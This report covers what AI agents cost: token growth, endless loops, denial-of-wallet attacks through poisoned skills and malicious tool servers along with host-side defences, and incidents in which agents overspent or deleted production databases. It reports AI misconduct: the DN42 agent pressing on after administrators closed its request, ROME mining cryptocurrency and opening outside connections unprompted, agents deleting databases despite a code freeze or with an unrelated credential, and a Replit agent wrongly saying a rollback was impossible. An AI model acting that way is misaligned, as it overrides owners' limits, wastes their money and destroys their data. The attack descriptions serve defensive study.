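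The agent may later need something that the summary left out. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models from two providers, on 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. When the host program deleted those results, each model completed two tasks. When it compressed them by a fixed rule, one model completed 10 and the other 11. Keeping the full history raised the average cost of a session by 21% to 36%. That increase is small compared with the figures in the table, probably because the test sessions were much shorter than 500 calls.

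A model's maximum context size limits what one call can cost. The news site The Decoder mentions contexts of up to one million tokens in Claude Code, and the example run would pass that size on its 499th call. The host program then has to shorten the history or stop, but by that point a call already costs about $4 without caching.

### What coding agents use in practice

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens agents use. They ran OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check each fix. Each of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2, attempted every problem four times. OpenHands kept the full history throughout each run, as in the formula.

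On average, an agent working on a software problem used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single-turn coding puzzle. The study's abstract gives both ratios as 1,000. The tasks differ, so these ratios don't show that a chat could have fixed the same software for a thousandth of the price.

Input accounted for most of the difference. Bai and colleagues attribute it to "exponential growth" in input tokens, but the growth is quadratic, as in the formula, if each addition is about the same size. For Sonnet 4.5, which they examined more closely, text read from the cache was the largest part of the bill at every stage, even though a cached token costs far less than an output token. The expensive steps in a run were those in which the agent added something new to its context, such as a long file or test results.

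The difference is much smaller in total traffic. eWeek's *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* reports an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz of data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Agents on OpenRouter used about five times as many tokens as people did, and much of that was cached input. These are totals, so the comparison can be between a few long agent runs and a great many short chats.

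An owner can't easily tell in advance which jobs will use a lot of tokens. In Bai and colleagues' study, the problem that used the most tokens took about seven million more than the one that used the fewest. Even when the same model attempted the same problem four times, its longest run typically used about twice as many tokens as its shortest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. This difference was largest on the problems that used the most tokens overall.

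Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then leveled off. In the expensive runs, the agent more often reopened files it had already read and re-edited files it had already changed. The choice of model mattered more. Kimi-K2 and Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the gap remained on the 230 problems that all eight models solved.

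(The cost formula in the study's appendix charges GPT-5's cached tokens at a fifth of the normal input price, while the price it quotes is a tenth. The study may therefore overstate GPT-5's cost in dollars, but this doesn't affect the token counts.)

Experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a professional developer were a weak guide to token use. Of the problems they expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour.

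The models' own estimates were not much better. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code and run existing tests, but not fix anything, and asked it to predict how many tokens the fix would take. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation, the highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. That accounts for only about 15% of the variation. Input tokens, which make up most of the bill, were generally harder to predict.

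All eight models underestimated token use, and their estimates for input tokens stayed small even when actual use reached millions. This happened even though the prompt included a worked example with a prediction of 1.27 million tokens. Without the example, most models didn't give an estimate as instructed, and the correlations for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

Having an agent estimate the cost of a job also costs money. GPT-5.2's estimate cost less than 6% as much as doing the job, and Sonnet 4.5's cost 32% as much. The older Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice the cost of the job on the estimate, so an owner would have saved money by letting them try the job instead.

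All of these models were at least a generation old by December 2026, and newer ones may predict better. Other methods may also work better than asking the agent. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) used a cheap trial measurement to predict the cost of a new coding task, and found that describing the work more carefully substantially reduced the number of tokens for some tasks. Owners can use such predictions to sort jobs into cheap and expensive, but not to determine what a particular run will cost, because two runs of the same job can differ so much.

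Until 2026, many people who used coding agents could ignore what each run cost, because they paid a flat monthly fee and the provider covered the expensive runs. On June 1 of that year, GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, began moving to charging by the token. According to The Decoder, GitHub had been charging much the same for a short question as for an agent session that ran for hours, and could no longer afford to. Under token-based billing, customers also pay for the tokens used in failed runs.

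### Loops that never finish

An agent's run normally ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, but nothing guarantees that it will. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a run that never ends an infinite agentic loop. When an ordinary program never finishes, a programmer can usually find the faulty condition in the code. But whether an agent finishes depends on its code, the underlying framework, the results its tools return and the stopping rule, and each of these can look correct on its own.

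Many loops begin with a retry. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that agents can get stuck when they "repeat the same action expecting different results". Suppose the shop's order system is down. The software that connects to it makes three attempts for each tool call, the model calls the search tool three times, and the host program runs the failed job three times, so one search becomes 27 requests. These retries end, but if any of the three layers has no limit, the agent may continue until the order system recovers or the money runs out.

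Two agents can also get stuck replying to each other. The shop's agent might thank a supplier for a delivery date, and the supplier's agent might acknowledge the thanks. If both have instructions to answer every message, the exchange can continue all weekend. Each owner pays for their own agent's side of the exchange, and neither agent has made an error that a monitoring program would report.

A vague goal can have the same effect with a single agent. If the shop owner asks for better product descriptions and tells the agent to continue until they are good, the model can always find another sentence to change. Bai and colleagues saw a milder version of this. Their models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the problems they all solved, and Kimi-K2 used about two million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models have no reliable way to recognize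 a hopeless task, so they keep trying and rereading. A fixed limit on steps would end such runs, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, which gives 25 steps as an example, warns that a limit also loses work on tasks that need more steps.

A loop gets more expensive as it continues because every failed attempt stays in the context. When the context is full, a simple host program might drop the oldest text before each call. This changes the beginning of the context every time, so caching stops working and each call to Opus 5.5 costs about $4. Anthropic's standard limit of two million input tokens a minute would allow two such calls a minute, or $480 an hour.

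At that rate, an agent would need about four days to spend $47,000, the sum in a widely repeated story about agents caught in a loop. The amount is therefore possible, at least for an account with a high monthly limit. But the story remains unconfirmed. No named victim has come forward, and no conventional engineering post-mortem has turned up.

There is firmer evidence that the underlying mistake exists in published software. Hou and colleagues built a tool that reads an agent's code without running it and looks for paths that can repeat a costly step with no effective limit. It reported 74 suspected flaws in 6,549 public projects. The researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects, or less than 1% of the total. This is a minimum, because the manual check could not reveal flaws the tool missed. The figure counts faulty code, and some of these loops may never have cost anyone money.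 Hou and colleagues point out that a loop can also do harm by repeating actions such as sending emails or issuing refunds.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected problem reports that users of AI coding tools had posted on GitHub and confirmed 547 safety failures. Most had nothing to do with spending. Two were classified as endless loops, two as renting too much, and 14 as exhausted computing resources, a category that also took in other endless loops. These counts are a poor measure of how common overspending is, because customers with an unexpectedly high bill are more likely to contact the billing department than the developers.

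### The DN42 scan

The best-known case of overspending in 2026 involved machines rather than tokens. DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practice running the technology behind the internet's main connections. On May 9, an account called JertLinc3522 posted a request on the site where members register. Lan Tian, a member of the network, reproduces the message in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). The account introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted it to join and index the network. It asked the administrators to do the registration because its instructions didn't allow it to write code in repositories. It set a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

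The administrators told it to read the guide and closed the request. The agent continued anyway and later submitted a registration of its own. It planned to build the index by scanning the network to see which addresses answered and what services they offered. Most DN42 members run small rented servers. According to InfoQ, people who discussed the case estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the scan.

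The agent had full access to its operator's AWS account. It chose five large machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit-per-second network connection, along with load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, and other services. It said it wanted to scan at 20 gigabits per second "with redundancy and fail-over capacity". On paper, one machine was fast enough for that, and a second would have provided the backup.

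The agent then made the mistake worse by repeatedly submitting a template to CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds everything listed in a template. The template described the whole arrangement, so AWS built additional copies of the machines and the services around them. Each request was valid, and the credential permitted it.

About a day later, the operator noticed charges on their card and shut the agent down. No alert had arrived in time because of how cloud billing works. The operator reported a bill of $6,531.30 to the network's mailing list and asked for cryptocurrency donations. That sum would have paid for the $5 server for more than a century. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Nothing in the story supports the word "bankrupted" in Lan Tian's title.

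Members also provoked the agent to some extent. Lan Tian's post has a section on wasting the agent's outgoing AWS traffic, which costs its owner money, and another on trying out traps that keep language models occupied. The operator blamed the bill on the duplicated machines and services, and nobody has published a breakdown showing how much the members' pranks added.

The precise sums make the evidence look stronger than it is. Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, notes that everything rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements. The original request is behind a sign-in, the email about the bill is missing from the public archive, and Lan Tian gives the total as both $6,531.30 and $6,531.10. One member of the network suspected a scam on the first day but couldn't see what anyone would gain from it. An anonymous operator who asks for donations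 has a reason to report a large bill, but this one also volunteered that AWS had cut it by 71%, which a swindler would be unlikely to do.

The operator said they would try again with a more restricted AWS key and a limit of 100 megabits per second, 1/200 of the agent's original target. They also concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". DN42 banned the agent and made a rule that only real people can take part.

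### An oversized database

The DN42 operator found out within a day, but a developer in a case from Al Hasan and Biswas's collection took longer. The developer had asked Claude Code to set up services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for a 35-megabyte development dataset, about the size of a few phone photos. The agent didn't check the dataset's size, compare prices or look at what the developer already had. It set up a database meant for large businesses at $375 a month and added duplicates of other services.

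The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost roughly $30. The database would account for $2,250 of that. Claude Code had given no warning about the price and had apparently completed the task, so the developer had little reason to check. Al Hasan and Biswas rate the incident as critical, the highest of their five levels, because the money was gone. Their source is the developer's report.

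The Azure charges, about $13 a day, were too small to attract attention, whereas the DN42 agent spent thousands of dollars in a day. Both agents committed their owners to the expense with only a few tool calls, and their token counts would not have looked unusual.

Both agents also rented more capacity than the job needed. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the Azure case to a lack of "cost awareness". Public examples of cloud setups may make this worse, since many describe large businesses that need spare capacity, and a model trained on them may include spare capacity by default. This is a guess that two cases can't test. Some agents presumably rent too little, but those cases are probably less likely to be reported because the owner gets a slow program instead of a large bill.

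### Computing power taken without permission

The agents in the DN42 and Azure cases rented too much while doing what someone had asked. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper in which a team at Alibaba introduced its agent model ROME, describes a stranger case. According to the paper, ROME used the company's machines to mine cryptocurrency during training, although nobody had told it to. This account is first-hand, unlike that of the $47,000 loop.

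The team was training ROME by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward as the model attempts tasks. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach the company's internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an intruder or a wrong setting, but the alerts kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs.

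They then compared the times of the alerts with their own records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred while the agent was using tools and running code, and they found in the logs that the model itself had started the actions that caused it. In one instance it had opened a remote-access connection to an address outside the company. It had also diverted graphics processors from training to mining. None of this was requested in its prompts or required for its tasks.

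This is good evidence that the mining happened and that an outside thief wasn't directing it. The team's account doesn't include how long the mining lasted, what it cost or who would have received the coins, so it is hard to tell whether this was a serious diversion of resources or a few brief attempts.

The cause is also unsettled. *Let It Flow* describes the behavior as "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. An instrumental action helps achieve some other goal, and some researchers expect capable agents to gather money and computing power as a means to whatever final goal they have. But the team also states that the mining did nothing for the tasks, so "side effect" fits better than "instrumental". The model had learned from about a million code repositories and from examples of people administering computers. It might have reproduced mining commands from that material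 while trying things out, with no further purpose. The team didn't run an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. It added training examples in which the agent takes the safe course, and called for more research on the problem.

ROME used processors that Alibaba had already given it to run on, and the DN42 agent used its operator's account. To keep running after its owner cut it off, an agent would need to find its own machines and money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) examines the possibility of an agent that earns money online, pays for its own computing and copies itself to other cloud providers. According to the paper, today's agents typically depend on resources that a person supplies.

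Evidence on whether agents could do without that person is mixed and partly out of date. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, compares two 2025 studies of whether agents can copy themselves and keep running. One, by Pan and colleagues, weakly supports the idea, and the other, by Black and colleagues, is weak evidence against it. No agent in either study kept running without human help through a realistic series of obstacles, which would include obtaining resources and avoiding detection. The review calls the overall evidence speculative.

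The June 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites research in which models succeeded at many of the component tasks, such as starting machines at a cloud provider, but couldn't complete the whole process. They had particular trouble with identity verification, where a cloud company may ask a new customer for a document or a working phone number, which an agent doesn't have.

The 2026 incidents partly fit this picture. Claude Mythos 5 never got the money for its phone number, while the model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family paid from a wallet it had found. Both needed small sums to finish a task, not to support themselves, and whether they got the money depended largely on what they happened to find.

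The two studies in the October review used models from 2025 or earlier, so the models of late 2026 may be able to do things those models couldn't. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) reports experiments in which models broke into other computers and copied themselves there without human help. This weakens the protection that identity checks and payment offer, because an agent that breaks into a computer doesn't have to open an account or rent anything, and the computer's owner pays for the electricity. The experiments don't show that an agent could survive for long once defenders were looking for it.

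## How attackers run up an agent owner's bill

An attacker can deliberately cause the kind of waste that agents produce by accident. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker makes a victim pay for unwanted work. The attacker doesn't need the owner's API key and can often act through a page the agent reads or a tool it calls.

### From cloud functions to agents

The term "denial of wallet" comes from serverless computing, in which a cloud provider runs a customer's function whenever a request arrives and charges for each run. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett defined it for such services in 2021, according to *Persistent Billable State* by Zhang and colleagues. Flooding an ordinary server with requests slows or stops it, which is called denial of service. When an attacker floods a cloud function, the provider can add capacity, so the function keeps working and its owner pays for every request.

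An attacker can make a single request to an agent cost far more by getting the model to read and write more text, so an attack may not need a flood of requests.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, treats this as part of a broader problem. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let users run a model excessively and without control. The results can include outages, financial losses and theft of the model, which someone can imitate by collecting enough of its answers. The category grew out of an older one on denial of service, and Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* says it now includes denial of wallet. According to Akamai, which sells security services, OWASP's 2026 edition keeps most of the categories but changes their priority.

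Unbounded consumption is a weakness in an application, and it can cost the owner money even if nobody exploits it. Denial of wallet is an attack that exploits this weakness.

### What the attacks enlarge

The cost of an agent's run depends on how much the model writes in each call, how much it reasons before answering, how many calls the agent makes and how much earlier text each call repeats. Researchers have found ways to increase all four.

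Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, searched for prompts of only 20 tokens that make a model keep writing until it reaches its output limit. On a server the researchers ran themselves, at most ten such requests a minute cut the rate of output to as little as 1% of normal. This is mainly denial of service against whoever runs the model, since an attacker who sends the prompts to a commercial API pays for the answers. It becomes denial of wallet if the attacker sends them through someone else's account, for example through a shop's public chatbot. Even then, the output limit caps the cost of each call. An answer of 32,768 tokens, the most the researchers allowed on their server, would cost 66 cents on Claude Opus 5.5.

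Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Providers charge for this text as output but often don't show it to the customer. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) made this reasoning longer by adding unrelated, laborious problems to material that a model consults. On one set of questions, OpenAI's o1 still answered every question correctly but used 46 times as many reasoning tokens, with the average rising from about 160 to 7,440. At Opus 5.5's output price, that increase would add about 15 cents per question.

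The effect on coding agents was smaller. When the added problems were in a skill file, reasoning grew by a factor of 2.8 in Claude Code and 12.7 in OpenCode, an open-source agent, and the programs they wrote still passed all their tests. The two agents ran on different models, so the difference may have little to do with the agents themselves. Newer models were not safer. Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Kumar, Roh and colleagues also tried three products that screen text for attacks, and none flagged the additions. *OTora* (2026) describes a related attack that gets an agent to contact an outside source chosen by the attacker and then prolongs its reasoning, again without affecting the result of the task.

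Other attacks increase the number of calls. In one cited by Zhang and colleagues, tools refer the agent to one another in a circle, which multiplied token use by up to 142. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, presents AgentDoS, a testing tool that found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025, since revised), 15 of the flaws have CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities. The flaws concern how agents handle resources in general, so some may exhaust the machine the agent runs on rather than the token budget.

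In LeechHijack, an attack published in 2025, a malicious tool's replies lead the agent to do a job for the attacker alongside the owner's task. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the attack, examined whether the agent still did the owner's task accurately and whether a later audit of its context would reveal the extra work. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) calls this kind of attack resource hijacking. As with other misuse of an agent's permissions, hiding the API key from the model doesn't prevent it.

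*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that users extend with skills made by other people. The attack mainly enlarges the context that the agent retains. A malicious skill sends the agent through several unnecessary steps before it provides the answer. Everything exchanged in those steps stays in the context, and the owner pays for it again with each later call.

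The researchers tested the skill in a complete OpenClaw installation with three commercially available models. Total input grew by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4. In the largest case, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the cost of a request rose from 1.9 cents to 28.6 cents at list prices. The model wrote only about 1,300 tokens, so nearly all the extra cost came from processing the context repeatedly. The actual charge would be lower, because about 91% of the input was cached and cached text is discounted.

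DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a short program to handle the tedious part of the steps, and its input grew less than threefold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost the most. In the most demanding version of the attack, the cost of a request rose from its usual 19 cents to $1.01, and the agent didn't return the expected result.

Even when the answer is right, a user waiting for it may become suspicious if it takes longer than usual, but nobody is waiting when the job is scheduled to run at night. In one Gemini run, the agent made nine more model calls than usual and took 56 seconds longer.

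### A tool server that prolongs the exchange

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that increases both the number of calls an agent makes and the amount it writes in each. The attacker controls an MCP server that the agent contacts for a legitimate task. The server requests further calls, presents them as a normal part of the procedure and gets the model to write a great deal in each one. It returns the correct answer only after the last call. The attacker doesn't change the names of the server's functions, the owner's request, the host program or the model.

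To make the attack more effective, the researchers had a language model repeatedly revise the server's wording. They kept revisions that led to longer exchanges in which the agent still completed its task. They then tested six models on the ToolBench and BFCL benchmarks, with 464 requests in total.

The largest proportional increase was on BFCL, where Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per request under attack, 658 times its usual 87. The smallest was 66 times, for Seed-32B on ToolBench. Seed-32B wrote more tokens under attack (85,037), but its ratio was lower because it also wrote much more when nobody attacked it. At Opus 5.5's output price, the attack on Seed-32B would cost $1.70 per request and the attack on Mistral Large would cost $1.15.

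The agents usually still completed the task. With Mistral Large on BFCL, the success rate was 83.8% with the honest server and 78.2% with the malicious one. Across all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, it fell by nine percentage points on average and by 19 in the worst case. The actual loss of accuracy was somewhat smaller, because Zhou and colleagues counted an attacked run as a failure if it gave the right answer after a short exchange.

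Content checks almost never caught the attack. Two models trained to judge safety and a prompt asking the model to examine its own behavior each flagged less than 3% of the attacked runs. Nothing in the text was offensive or dangerous, and the extra calls looked like part of the job. Limits on tokens or tool calls capped the cost, but the attack adapted and used as much of the allowance as it could.

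These tests ran on a simulator, with prepared tool results and tasks that needed only one tool. The researchers ran the models on their own hardware, so no provider charged them by the token, and they measured the load on the hardware instead. The attack cut the speed of another, harmless job on the same machines by about half. A company that runs its own models might therefore first notice such an attack when its service slows down. *Clawdrain*, which used a real agent and commercial models, reported much less extreme results, but it also used different tasks and counted input instead of output, so the difference can't all be due to the simulator.

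### Paying for the same text again

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who has gained control of the answers from a remote service the owner connected earlier. The service's name, address and description stay the same, so a list of approved tools offers no protection. The attacker cannot access the owner's machine or the credential for the model.

A small experiment shows how the charges recur. An agent fetched a three-page document, and the service added 400 tokens of padding to its first answer only. Each of the next three model calls contained about 400 extra tokens, although the later answers were clean. When the service padded every answer, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. When the host program removed the padding before the next call, the excess disappeared. The agent completed its task in all eight sessions. (The researchers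 excluded the token counts from two of them because of unexplained jumps.)

The main tests covered 243 sessions with six model families, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. In the most extreme session, which used Mistral Large, the total input was 14,293 times that of the first call.

The result depended heavily on whether the model kept going. Under the simplest attack, the median ratio was 5,778 for GPT-4o but only 107 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.3 stopped within two turns in all nine of its runs. Stopping early limits the damage, but the owner can't rely on it, because some other attacks kept Llama 3.3 going for longer.

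For 78 sessions, the researchers could calculate a cost from the provider's list prices:

| What the service did | Priced sessions | Mean cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave ordinary answers | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 |
| Padded every answer | 16 | $1.434 | $3.404 |
| Varied the form and length of the padding | 14 | $1.182 | $2.994 |
| Sent the agent from one tool to another | 3 | $0.475 | $1.066 |
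| Started with short answers, then padded more | 19 | $0.526 | $0.715 |
| Prompted the model to write long answers | 3 | $0.290 | $0.808 |
| Lengthened its answers on a fixed schedule | 14 | $0.342 | $1.368 |
| All attacks | 69 | $0.820 | $3.404 |

The attacks that started small to avoid attention cost the owner less on average than the cruder ones. Some of the groups are very small, and the ordinary sessions are only a rough baseline because their task was different from that of the attacked sessions.

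### From a ratio to a loss

The most expensive session in the study cost $3.40, so a ratio of 14,293 does not mean a ruinous bill. The ratio is so high partly because the first call contains little more than the instructions and a short request, while the total includes everything the agent reads afterward, counted again each time it is reread. Ordinary sessions have high ratios too. Their median was between 24 and 55 in five of the six model families, and one GPT-4o session reached 209. The average attacked session cost about 59 times as much as the average ordinary one.

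Ratios from different studies aren't comparable either, because researchers divide by different things. The costs for *OverThink* and *Beyond Max Tokens* below apply Opus 5.5's output price to the tokens the researchers counted:

| Study | Largest ratio | What the ratio compares | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clawdrain* | 16.4 | Input per request, with and without the skill | $0.29 per request |
| *OverThink* | 46 | Reasoning per question, with and without the attack | $0.15 per question |
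| *Beyond Max Tokens* | 658 | Output per request, with the malicious and the honest server | $1.15 per request |
| *Persistent Billable State* | 14,293 | A session's total input and the input of its first call | At most $3.40 per priced session |

An owner's loss is the extra cost of a session multiplied by the number of sessions the attacker affects. Using Zhang and colleagues' figures, a day's charges would be:

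| Sessions per day | Ordinary sessions | Attacked, at the mean cost | Attacked, at the highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.14 | $8.20 | $34 |
| 100 | $1.40 | $82 | $340 |
| 1,440 (one per minute) | $20 | $1,181 | $4,902 |
| 10,000 | $140 | $8,200 | $34,040 |

An online shop that uses its agent ten times a day would lose about $240 a month at the mean cost. If the agent checked for new orders every minute, the loss would be almost $35,000 a month, assuming nobody checked the bill. A loss of $1 million, like those in the largest LLMjacking cases, would take about 1.2 million attacked sessions. A thief with a stolen key could do the same damage much faster by sending requests continuously, while an attacker who controls a tool has to wait for the owner's agent to use it. The attacker doesn't have to wait if outsiders can start sessions themselves, for example by writing to a customer-service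 agent.

A poisoned web page may spread the loss over many owners. If 10,000 agents read a page that adds 15 cents to each one's costs, their owners lose $1,500 in total, but no single owner loses enough to investigate.

The table's figures could be too high for short tasks because they leave out cache discounts. When Zhang and colleagues included these discounts in a comparison of matched four-turn tasks, they found much smaller effects. Padding every answer raised the cost by 25% with one provider and 31% with the other. The attack that started small did not change the cost with one provider and was 12% cheaper than an ordinary session with the other.

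They could also be too low for expensive models. Kumar, Roh and colleagues give a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro. At that price, the 57,255 tokens that Mistral Large wrote would cost $15.46, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-5.5 Pro would follow the malicious server's requests.

### Checks before the next call

The host program is well placed to stop these attacks because it controls what goes into each call. It could delete old tool results, including the padding, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests of shortened histories, most tasks that depended on earlier results failed after deletion. Compressing the results worked better, and because the compression followed a fixed rule, it required no extra model call that an attacker could inflate.

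Compression makes each call smaller but doesn't limit the number of calls. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the host program check four things before each new call: the size of the context, how fast it is growing, the number of tool calls and the money spent so far. If any is over its limit, the program doesn't make the call.

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against the checks at three levels of strictness, and the checks stopped every attack at every level. The growth check was the most important. Without it, the other checks still stopped the attacks but usually took two to four turns longer, and in five of the six kinds of attack the cost rose by a factor of 4 to 15.

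A recorded attack can't adapt to a defense, so this test was easier than a real attack would be. The researchers therefore built seven harder sequences, most of them designed to stay below the growth limit. The other checks caught those, and none cost more than 10.5 cents. In 25 live sessions, the checks stopped 23 attacks, and the provider's limit on request size stopped the other two.

The checks sometimes stopped legitimate work too. The growth check raised false alarms in only two of 1,050 ordinary runs, but the original limit on tool calls interrupted all 60 runs of legitimate jobs with 8 to 12 steps. A revised limit that also factored in growth interrupted none of them, although the spending limit still stopped seven.

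In a separate test, 13 of 24 jobs finished under a fixed spending limit of 10 cents. The limit stopped nine others after they had passed nine of their ten milestones, so the owner would have paid for most of the work without getting a result. When the limit could rise to 16 cents after verified progress, 22 jobs finished. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the larger budget alone might explain the improvement. An attacker could also use up either budget to interrupt the job.

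To see whether developers already use such safeguards, the researchers examined public code for MCP servers and related software. They read the full code of 95 randomly chosen repositories and found that 17 had at least one of the four kinds of safeguard. Only one repository limited cost, and none had all four kinds. An earlier quick search of a few files from each of 3,830 repositories had found safeguards in 1.9% of them, but it missed 16 of the 17 repositories identified by the full reading.

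The audit doesn't show that agents' owners are equally unprotected. It mostly covered the servers that supply tools, while Zhang and colleagues argue that the host program should make the checks. It also couldn't detect limits that an owner sets in a deployment's configuration or on the provider's website. The researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of the official MCP software kit for Python, who closed the report on the grounds that the host program should limit what returns to the model. That division of labor is reasonable, but it leaves the owner unprotected if the host program's developers haven't added limits either.

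### Evidence of real attacks

There appears to be no confirmed case of an attacker using poisoned text or a malicious tool server to run up an agent owner's bill. The studies describe only experiments. Zhang and colleagues say they don't assess how common such attacks are or what would motivate them.

Some attacks may have gone unrecognized, because if the agent returns the right answer, an inflated bill looks much like the bill for a long but legitimate run. Even runs of the same job can differ greatly in cost, so an owner would have to inspect the tool results to tell the difference.

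Lack of motive is probably also part of the explanation. LLMjacking produces large bills because thieves can sell the access they steal. Most denial-of-wallet attacks give the attacker nothing to sell, so they mainly suit someone who wants to harm a competitor or extort money. An intruder who controls a company's tool server may well prefer to steal data, as the Drift thief did. LeechHijack is an exception because the attacker gets useful work out of it, but buying cheap access from a relay is probably easier.

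The closest known real event is the DN42 scan, though nobody has shown how much the members' pranks added to the operator's bill. Relays have a clearer financial motive because they can charge customers for every extra token. Some of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested reported thousands of unexplained tokens.

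## How agents delete stored data, and what makes it recoverable

An agent can delete a company's database with one cheap request, so limits on spending or on the number of calls do little to prevent it. Coding agents did this in three well-known cases in 2025 and 2026, each time deleting a production database, the one a live product depends on. All three owners got their data back from copies they hadn't known they could use.

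### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service where people build and run software with the help of an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an application. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission.

According to Wang and colleagues, the agent's task seemed to require changing the database. The agent had credentials for the production database, which was used for both development and the live site. It deleted the database, including more than 1,200 records. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's own rollback feature restored the data, according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026).

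Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, but most other details come from Lemkin's posts. Fortune (2025) quotes Lemkin as saying that, given what he had learned since, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt the situation offline to see whether the shared database could explain the loss. In their version, the project's automatic tests recreated a table in the production database, so an agent that ran the tests to check a bug fix wiped the live records without setting out to delete anything. Current models did this in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the records survived in all 15 sessions. A shared database can therefore cause such a loss, although something other than a test may have deleted Lemkin's data.

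### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata) describes using Claude Code to move a website to AWS. The site was going to share infrastructure with DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of students' work. The agent advised keeping the two separate, but sharing would save $5 to $10 a month.

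Grigorev managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud services from a written description and records what it has built in a state file. That file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing services and started building everything again. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to identify the duplicates, so that only those would be deleted.

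During the cleanup, Grigorev copied the old Terraform files to the new computer for the agent to use as a comparison. He didn't notice that the agent had replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent then stopped removing the duplicates one at a time and said it would be cleaner to have Terraform destroy what Terraform had created. This seemed logical to him, so he let it continue. Terraform destroyed everything listed in the old file, including the database, and the database's automatic snapshots were deleted with it. The agent needed no extra credential, because it was already using Grigorev's access to AWS.

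The deletion happened at about 11 p.m. on February 26. Grigorev couldn't find a usable snapshot in his AWS console. He paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his AWS costs, and the support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

The loss began with a small setup mistake on a new laptop (Fortune, 2026). At first, the mistake produced only some unwanted duplicates. The live platform was in danger only after the old state file replaced the new one. These details come from Grigorev, who calls the incident "my fault".

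### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes an incident at the company in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday, April 24 (some reports say the 25th), the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. When it found a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the company's cloud provider, Railway.

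To do that, the agent needed a credential, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the credential to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request to delete the volume that held the production database, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so the request deleted them too. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and that the latest backup he could still use was three months old.

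On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these firms piece together reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

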